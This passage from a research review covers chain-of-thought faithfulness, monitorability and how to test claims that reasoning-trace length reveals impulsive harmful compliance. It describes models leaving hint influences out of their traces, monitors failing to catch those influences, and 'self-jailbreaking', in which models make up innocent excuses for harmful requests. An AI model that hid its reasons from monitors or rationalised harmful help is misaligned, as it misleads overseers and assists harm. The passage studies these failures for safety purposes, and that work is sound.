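| Trace only | 5,820 | 4,276 |
| Neither | 1,236 | 4,348 |

Traces that did not mention the hint were about as long as those in the largest group that did. The comparison pools different models and relies on keywords such as "expert" and "source", which a long trace is more likely to contain by chance. Even so, it does not support the idea that longer traces are more faithful, and it gives little support to the idea that they are less faithful. The table also shows why the trace is useful, since in more than half of the cases a reader who saw only the answer would have found no sign of the hint.

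### Is an omission a false account?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that omits a hint can be incomplete without misdescribing what the model did. They took traces that models had generated with a hint but that didn't mention it, and attached them to the same questions without the hint. The traces still made the hinted answer more likely, so the hint had shaped the reasoning, which then influenced the answer.

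Their other main argument is weaker. For one small Gemma model, the chance that at least one trace mentioned a professor's opinion rose to about 90% when they sampled 16 traces per question. But a model that mentioned the opinion in just 13% of its traces would also reach about 90%. Someone investigating a particular case of harmful compliance has only the trace from that case, and sampling 15 more can't show what influenced that answer.

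An incomplete reasoning trace can be as damaging to a safety investigation as a false one. If a model helped because the user claimed to be a police officer, but the trace includes only the educational value of the answer, a developer reading it will try to fix the wrong thing.

### Why longer reasoning can still help a monitor

A monitor is a person or another model that checks a model's behaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect some property of that behaviour from the trace, such as whether a hint changed the answer. The trace can be incomplete as long as it contains enough clues.

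OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) measured this across many tasks. Some tests changed the prompt and checked whether the monitor could detect the effect. Others checked whether the trace contained the steps needed for a solution, or whether the monitor could tell that the model had cheated. The main score combines how often the monitor catches the behaviour with how often it correctly finds nothing, so flagging everything earns no credit. Leading models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 overall, and longer traces tended to be more monitorable. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) cites that last result as a reason for running its own tests at high effort.

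This is compatible with what Chen and colleagues found. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a hint changes every answer:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 500 tokens, hint mentioned in 60% | 1,000 tokens, hint mentioned in 70% |
| Hard questions | 2,000 tokens, hint mentioned in 20% | 4,000 tokens, hint mentioned in 30% |

Raising the effort setting increases the share of traces that mention the hint from 40% to 50%. At high effort, however, traces that omit the hint are longer on average (3,100 tokens) than traces that mention it (1,900 tokens). A developer who can choose the effort setting should choose high effort, but a reader shouldn't trust a 4,000-token trace more than a 1,000-token one.

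Evidence from newer models supports a modest benefit from more reasoning. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models clues to a user's views. They then checked whether models whose answers followed those views said they had decided to tailor them. Higher reasoning effort made two GPT-OSS models say so more often in every condition. But at every effort setting, models said so less often when the clue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. A long trace from a model working through someone's inbox may therefore be less informative than a shorter one from a plain conversation.

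High effort can also leave most influences undetected. Duzan and Cooper Stickland asked seven models to make everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark against the option each model normally chose. Even a monitor that knew which remark to look for detected its influence in only 16% of the cases where a model switched its choice. For three of the models, the monitor saw only summaries of the traces, which may have omitted some mentions of the remark. On OpenAI's metric, these choices scored 0.16 and a coding task in the same study scored 0.81.

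Detection improved when the models had to reason through a remark before it could influence them. Instead of stating that an airline's owner had mistreated its workers, the researchers spread the fact across a chain of companies that a model had to connect in its trace. Detection rose from 12% to 51% for the remarks they could convert this way. This suggests that extra tokens reveal the most when the model needs them to reach its answer. Recognising that a request is harmful usually doesn't require this kind of reasoning, so the reason for a safety decision may never appear in the trace, however long it is.

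### Training a model to reason briefly

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) changed trace length directly by training three open models on mathematics problems with methods designed to shorten reasoning. They then tested the models on other tasks.

When the models adjusted an answer to suit a user's views, a monitor could detect this almost as well with traces up to 70% shorter. A model can disclose that influence in one sentence. On medical questions with a misleading remark, such as that most colleagues favour a certain diagnosis, most of the trained models lost little monitorability. The exception was a method that trains a model to follow a token target given in the prompt. When the researchers set the target to 512 tokens, the lowest of the three they tried, the monitorability score was more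 than 0.2 below the original in all three models.

The size of the loss depended more on how far a model's traces had shrunk from their original length than on how many tokens remained. With the 512-token target, the Olmo model generated longer traces than one of the shortened Qwen models but scored 0.49, compared with that Qwen model's 0.83. So a developer can't set a single minimum length that makes every model's traces trustworthy.

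Shortened traces failed in two ways. In one Qwen model, the share of hinted answers whose traces seemed to ignore the remark rose from 6% to 40%. In another, the traces still mentioned the remark, but increasingly as confirmation of a medical argument rather than as the reason for the answer, and a keyword search would count those mentions as disclosures.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, by testing how much a model's trace helps other models predict its answers to similar questions. If the other models predict 70% of the answers without the trace and 79% with it, the trace has closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. This percentage fell significantly in 11 of 15 cases after training, but in one Qwen model it rose from 29.8% to 33.1% although the traces were 65% shorter. Most of the losses came from models answering less consistently. For example, the original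 Olmo model named blood glucose as the main sign of diabetes, and its answers followed glucose closely. After training, the model still described glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, but it also diagnosed diabetes in about a quarter of its answers for patients with normal glucose.

### Innocent explanations that the user never gave

In safety decisions, the reason that changes a model's answer may come from its own trace. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied models that had learned to reason from mathematics, science or programming problems. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote in its trace that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing defences. Nothing in the prompt supported that guess, but the model gave a plan.

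Before the reasoning training, the models gave harmful help on fewer than 5% of the test prompts. Afterwards they did so on 60–95%, and 20–60% of those failures had at least one such excuse in the trace. In more than 85% of the traces with excuses, the model had correctly identified the request as harmful. The researchers set the reasoning at 500 tokens throughout, so the study can't show whether longer traces contain more excuses, but it does show that the important difference between traces can be entirely in their content.

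A long trace that ends in harmful compliance could have come about in at least three ways:

| Explanation | What a reader might find in the trace |
|---|---|
| Misjudgment | The model accepts a claim that the user really made, or misses why the request is dangerous |
| Rationalisation | The model identifies the harm, then supplies an excuse that isn't in the prompt |
| Text after the fact | The model starts planning the answer, and any discussion of harm comes later |

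All three can take 2,000 tokens, and each calls for a different remedy.

Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses had any effect. In 102 traces, they kept the text before an excuse and regenerated the sentence containing it until the new sentence had no excuse. The original excuses shifted the model's activations towards compliance and away from treating the request as harmful, while the replacements caused almost no shift. Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse also made refusals more common. This is good evidence that the excuses had an effect, although the regeneration test measured activations, not how often the model ultimately refused.

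Neither an excuse nor a mention of the risk is enough to show how a trace will end. After the researchers added 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests on the test, but about 37% of its safe responses still had excuses in their traces. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), eight models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of traces, whether or not they had instructions to pursue profit. But with those instructions, the share of traces that dismissed the risk on financial grounds and then permitted the action rose from 6.4% to 11.9%.

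### What reading can separate

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) classified 500 traces in which a model had given in to misleading pressure. On factual questions, 35% of the traces reached the correct conclusion before the model gave the wrong answer, and in 63% the reasoning itself was flawed. On moral questions, the figures were 16% and 82%. Token counts can't distinguish between these two kinds of failure. *HarmThoughts* (2026) offers a finer method, with 16 labels for how each sentence moves the reasoning towards or away from harmful compliance.

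Reading is less reliable for identifying text written after the decision was made, because a sentence that had no effect can look just like one that did. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open models often kept generating reasoning after their internal activations indicated a settled answer. Most apparent changes of mind in the refusal experiments likewise had no detectable effect. A reader needs resampling to check whether an excuse came too late to affect the decision.

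Some rationalisation may be predictable before the model starts its trace. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained probes on a model's activations to detect when it would justify a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. A probe applied before the first token of the trace did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, after reading the whole trace. A stronger reader might have done better, and the probe may have relied on features of the prompt. But a probe applied at the end of the trace beat GPT-5-nano, so the activations held evidence of rationalisation that GPT-5-nano had not found in the text.

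## How to test a claim based on trace length

Suppose a developer notices that a model's traces are shorter when it complies with harmful requests than when it refuses them, and concludes from this that its harmful compliance is impulsive. To test this, the developer needs a definition of "impulsive" that doesn't mention length. A workable one is that the model commits to helping sooner than it commits to refusing the same request, and that it would help less often if it weighed the request for longer. The developer can check the timing by running the same request repeatedly, but needs an experiment to check whether weighing the request for longer would make the model help less often.

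### Comparing runs of the same prompt

In this invented example, the developer has run two harmful requests 100 times each. Request A is a short prompt with a familiar fictional framing, and request B is long and technical.

| | Complied | Mean trace (tokens) | Refused | Mean trace (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | 80 | 300 | 20 | 200 |
| Request B | 20 | 1,000 | 80 | 800 |
| Both | 100 | 440 | 100 | 680 |

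In the pooled figures, traces are 35% shorter when the model complies than when it refuses. But within each request, traces are longer when the model complies, by 50% for A and 25% for B. The pooled figures mislead because 80% of the compliances come from request A, which gets short traces whether the model complies or refuses. Running each prompt repeatedly lets us compare compliances and refusals on the same prompt, which Wang's puzzle data did not allow.

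Each prompt must sometimes lead the model to comply and sometimes to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues required a standard deviation of at least 0.43 in compliance scores that ran from 0 to 1. If every score were 0 or 1, this threshold would admit prompts with compliance rates between about 25% and 75%. The developer should choose prompts using one set of runs and analyse another, because a prompt can split evenly in ten pilot runs by luck. Because of this selection, the study can't show whether the model is impulsive on prompts where it always helps.

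Detecting small differences takes many runs. If the number of tokens before commitment has a standard deviation of 100 on each prompt, an 80% chance of detecting a 20-token difference requires about 390 compliances and 390 refusals. Twenty prompts with 40 runs each would be enough if the outcomes split evenly and the difference were the same for every prompt. If the difference varies between prompts, adding prompts helps more than adding runs per prompt.

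Davidson's analysis of human response times is a good template. It used the logarithm of each time, gave every participant a separate baseline, and accounted for the fact that decisions by the same person tend to be similar. In a test of trace length, each prompt would take the place of a participant. All runs should use the same model version, effort setting and instructions, with a token cap high enough that almost every trace finishes. The developer should report unfinished traces as a third outcome.

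### Separating the decision from the answer

The reversal in the table doesn't refute the claim, because the compliant traces include answer planning. Suppose the model helps with request A in some traces and refuses in others. When it helps, it commits after 100 tokens and uses another 200 to plan its answer. When it refuses, it commits after 150 tokens and uses another 50 to word the refusal. The compliant traces are 50% longer, even though the model decides to help a third sooner than it decides to refuse.

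Having the model answer with one letter for "help" or "refuse" would avoid the need to plan either response, but it could measure a decision that the model wouldn't make in normal use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, and read provisional predictions from the models' successive layers. The correct letter emerged abruptly in the middle layers on multiple-choice questions, whereas refusal built up gradually on open-ended ones. This pattern held in all three subjects despite very different refusal rates, which suggests that the format caused it.

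The developer can instead look at how an ordinary answer would begin. In the same study, most of Llama's refusals began with "I", while almost none of its compliant answers did, and the same pattern held for "I" or "As" in Qwen. The developer could check which words begin refusals in their own model, then close a trace at some point and read the probability that the answer starts with one of those words.

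Resampling can then locate the commitment point, and ending the reasoning there can show whether the rest of the trace affects the outcome. On their reasoning tasks, Scalena and colleagues shortened traces this way by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance.

### Both errors, and an experiment

A model that usually commits to helping early might be hasty, or it might lean towards helping. Harmful requests alone can't separate these explanations, so the developer should pair each one with a similarly worded harmless request. The two explanations predict different errors:

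| | Early decisions on harmful requests | Early decisions on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | More compliance than among late decisions | More refusal than among late decisions |
| A lean towards helping | More compliance than among late decisions | More compliance than among late decisions |

If haste causes the errors, the model more often complies with harmful requests and more often refuses harmless ones when it decides early. If a lean towards helping causes them, its early decisions are worse on harmful requests but better on harmless ones.

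To test for causation, the developer could assign runs at random to three conditions. In the first, the model reasons as usual. In the second, the trace opens with sentences that weigh the request. These sentences should come from the model's own earlier runs, because handwritten ones may have less effect, and the developer should choose them without knowing how those runs ended. In the third, the trace opens with the same number of tokens of meaningless filler.

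The test needs a filler condition because even an empty reasoning phase can change behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on data that was 75% harmful and compared it with a version trained on no harmful data. The gap between the two models on a measure of self-interest was 23 percentage points when they answered without reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of their own reasoning. After 256 tokens of repeated dots, or of a repeated sentence about thinking carefully, the gap was 15 points. Filler thus narrowed the gap about 45% as much as real reasoning did. If harmful compliance falls equally in the weighing and filler conditions, the developer can't attribute the improvement to weighing the request.

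### Deciding in advance what would refute the claim

The developer should write down the criteria before collecting the data. For example:

- The timing claim passes if the whole 95% confidence interval shows the model committing to compliance at least 10% sooner than to refusal on the same prompts.
- It fails if the whole interval lies below 10%, including results where compliance comes later. Anything else is inconclusive.
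- The causal claim passes if weighing reduces harmful compliance by at least 5 percentage points more than filler does, without a similar rise in over-refusal. It fails if the confidence interval rules out a reduction of that size.

An estimate of 15% sooner, with an interval from 5% to 25%, would therefore be inconclusive. The developer should also settle the definition of commitment in advance, because moving the threshold from 95% to 99% agreement among continuations could change the result. Davidson repeated the main analyses with outliers included and with another measure of response time. The developer could likewise report results at both thresholds and say in advance which one is decisive.

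### Fitting a drift-diffusion model

The developer could use repeated runs to measure how often the model refuses and how its commitment point varies. Psychologists fit the drift-diffusion model to similar data, but no study appears to have fitted it to refusals. Davidson studied content moderation, a closely related subject, but used regression to relate token counts to the time people took.

The simplest version has four parameters to estimate and the full version has seven, according to *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making*. The three extra parameters let the drift rate, starting point and non-decision time vary between trials. Heathcote and Matzke (2022) note that even the full version is limited to two choices. A test would therefore need a rule, set in advance, for whether partial answers count as refusals.

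Before trusting a fit, the developer should test parameter recovery by simulating data with known parameters, fitting the model to it, and checking that the estimates match. Recovery can fail if there are too few runs or the prompt is unsuitable. The fair judge from the earlier examples is right 88% of the time, with a drift rate times boundary separation of 2. With 200 runs, sampling error alone could put the estimate of that product anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.5. If a model refuses 199 times out of 200, the product could be anywhere from about 3.6 to 9. The developer can therefore learn little about how strong the evidence is or how cautious the model is from prompts with nearly constant outcomes.

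The fitted model must also reproduce the whole distribution of commitment points. Fudenberg and colleagues provide a formal test. The analyst estimates p, the probability of the more common choice, at each decision time. The distance from the starting point to either boundary at that time is then

boundary distance = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2 × drift rate)

With a drift rate of 1 and p at 88%, the distance to each boundary is 1, which matches the fair judge's separation of 2. The analyst simulates decisions with the estimated drift rate and boundaries, then compares the simulated and observed shares in each time interval. But the test assumes that accumulation starts midway between the boundaries and that all the measured time is spent deciding. A safety-trained model that leans towards refusal could fail the test even if the rest of the theory were correct.

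A good fit means little if the model could have fitted any data. In *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) argue that this is true of a model with unrestricted variation between trials. *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) replies that this is unsurprising, and that nobody had proposed such a model in over half a century. Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon objected the same year that the unfalsifiable versions involve little or no diffusion. In the standard model, most of the variation in response times comes from noise within each trial.

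These replies defend the model as psychologists use it, with restrictions that have worked for human data but have no such track record for reasoning traces. An analyst who tries one distribution of drift rates after another until one fits the refusals would be close to the situation Jones and Dzhafarov describe.

Predicting new data is a better safeguard. Suppose the developer believes that high effort only widens the boundaries. Widening the fair judge's boundaries enough to raise its mean decision time from 0.76 to 1.36 cut its errors from 12% to about 5%. Now suppose a reasoning model matches the fair judge at low effort and slows down as much at high effort, but still makes errors 12% of the time. The developer's explanation is then wrong, even if the drift-diffusion model fits each effort setting well separately.

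### Fitting choices instead of lengths

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) fitted a different evidence-accumulation model to the choices of people and language models, rather than to trace lengths. In each game, one of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players tried the buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then named the biased one. People identified it correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the best possible strategy.

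The parameter β describes how a player weighs past evidence. At zero, every round counts equally. When β is positive, the player is forgetful, and older evidence counts less. At 0.1, for example, evidence from ten rounds earlier has 37% of the weight of the latest evidence. When β is negative, the player is stubborn, and early evidence counts most. GPT-OSS-20B was stubborn at low reasoning effort, but its β was close to zero at high effort. Stubbornness resembles deciding too early, and the researchers measured it without counting tokens.

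They also did more to validate their model than check that it fit the data well. For all 38 players and conditions, it predicted held-out choices better than each player's usual choice frequencies did. They could recover its parameters from simulated data, although β was hard to estimate for players who chose almost at random.

Token counts would have been a misleading guide to where reasoning helped. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in the sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final decision. Yet across eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from poor final decisions by 10.9 percentage points and losses from poor sampling by only 3.0.

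A researcher could adapt this method to refusals by revealing facts about a request one at a time, in random order, with some suggesting harm and others an innocent purpose, and then estimating how much a fact's position changes its effect on refusal. A model that relied almost entirely on the first few facts would be impulsive, however long its trace was. The buttons have known probabilities, but nobody knows how much a claim to be a chemist should count, so the researcher would need to estimate each fact's effect from separate runs.

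### Other measures of reasoning

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) developed a less compute-intensive way to follow a decision. They cut a trace at every tenth of its length, made the model answer immediately at each cut, and recorded the probability of each possible answer. On two multiple-choice tests, models were 18 to 33 percentage points more accurate with their own full traces than without reasoning.

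Replacing each trace with random tokens of equal length changed accuracy by −4 to +4 points. Using an equally long trace from another question changed it by −18 to +3 points, and shuffling the tokens of the original trace left gains of 0.3 to 11 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the trace's content about that question. The same controls could show whether a refusal depends on a trace's content or merely on having a trace.

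To test a claim about impulsiveness, the developer should cut traces at fixed token counts instead of at tenths of their length. In the earlier example, a model used 100 tokens to decide in both a 150-token refusal and a 1,200-token compliance. If it decided first, it would commit 67% of the way through the refusal's trace but 8% of the way through the compliance's, so compliance would look impulsive only because planning made its trace longer. Formatting can also distort the results. Qwen3-8B put its answer in a mathematical box in 27% of its traces, which biased the forced answer towards "A" and lowered accuracy at the end. An analyst could have mistaken this for a late change of mind.

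In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the deep-thinking ratio, the share of all output tokens that the model settles only in its late layers. At each layer, they compute a provisional prediction of the next token and compare it with the final layer's prediction. A token counts as deep if the two first become sufficiently similar in roughly the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model).

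The researchers sampled 25 responses to each mathematics or science question, sorted them into five groups by their ratio of deep tokens, and compared the groups' accuracy. The correlation between this ratio and accuracy averaged 0.69 across 32 combinations of model and test, compared with −0.59 for token count. Preferring shorter responses would therefore have given a correlation of 0.59, not far below 0.69. High correlations are also easier to get with five groups than with individual responses. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on one mathematics test, the correlation was −0.66, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy.

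None of these tests involved refusals. Common words tend to settle early, while the tokens after an equals sign settle late, so a harmful answer full of calculations might have a high ratio even if the model did little reasoning about whether to refuse. Measuring only the tokens before the model commits to a decision would reduce this problem.

| Measure | What the researcher needs | What it can show about early commitment |
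|---|---|---|
| Trace length | A token count | Very little, because it includes planning |
| Resampling | Ability to edit and continue traces | When the final outcome becomes predictable |
| Trajectory probing | Editable traces and answer probabilities | Which response the model would give if stopped |
| Deep-thinking ratio | Predictions from every layer | Unknown for refusals |

### Testing the methods on known cases

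Psychologists have tested their methods on data where the correct answer was already known. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, 17 teams analysed 14 data sets without knowing what the experimenters had changed between conditions. The teams mostly reached similar conclusions, although their choice of method made some difference. Many simple methods did as well as complex ones. In *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models*, Schumacher, Schnuerch and colleagues (2024) varied the difficulty of a colour task and told 14 people to favour either speed or accuracy. The fitted parameters closely followed these changes, although the fitting method had no information about the conditions.

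Researchers could build a similar test for reasoning traces by training four versions of one open model on harmless stand-in requests. Two versions would decide early, from a single word in the prompt. The other two would decide late, from a calculation too hard to do without writing it out. For each kind, one version would learn to generate long traces and the other short ones:

| | Short trace | Long trace |
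|---|---|---|
| Decides early | Token 25 of 200 | Token 25 of 1,000 |
| Decides late | Token 150 of 200 | Token 800 of 1,000 |

The researchers would have to confirm that training had worked. If a late-deciding model performs at chance without a trace but is nearly always right with one, it can't have decided before doing the calculation. Changing the key word, but not the later text, should reverse an early-deciding model's response.

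Analysts would then receive unlabelled runs and try to identify the early deciders. Analysts who relied on total length could not distinguish an early decider that writes 1,000 tokens from a late decider that writes the same number. The researchers could also train models on mixtures containing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% early decisions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* did with known doses of harmful data. A useful measure should rise with the share of early decisions the models actually make.

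There is little reason to expect a method that fails on these models to work on a commercial one. Even a method that passes could fail there, because an ordinary safety decision may not depend on a single word or calculation. The test should therefore include models whose decisions depend on several facts spread through the trace, so that the outcome becomes predictable gradually rather than at a single commitment point.
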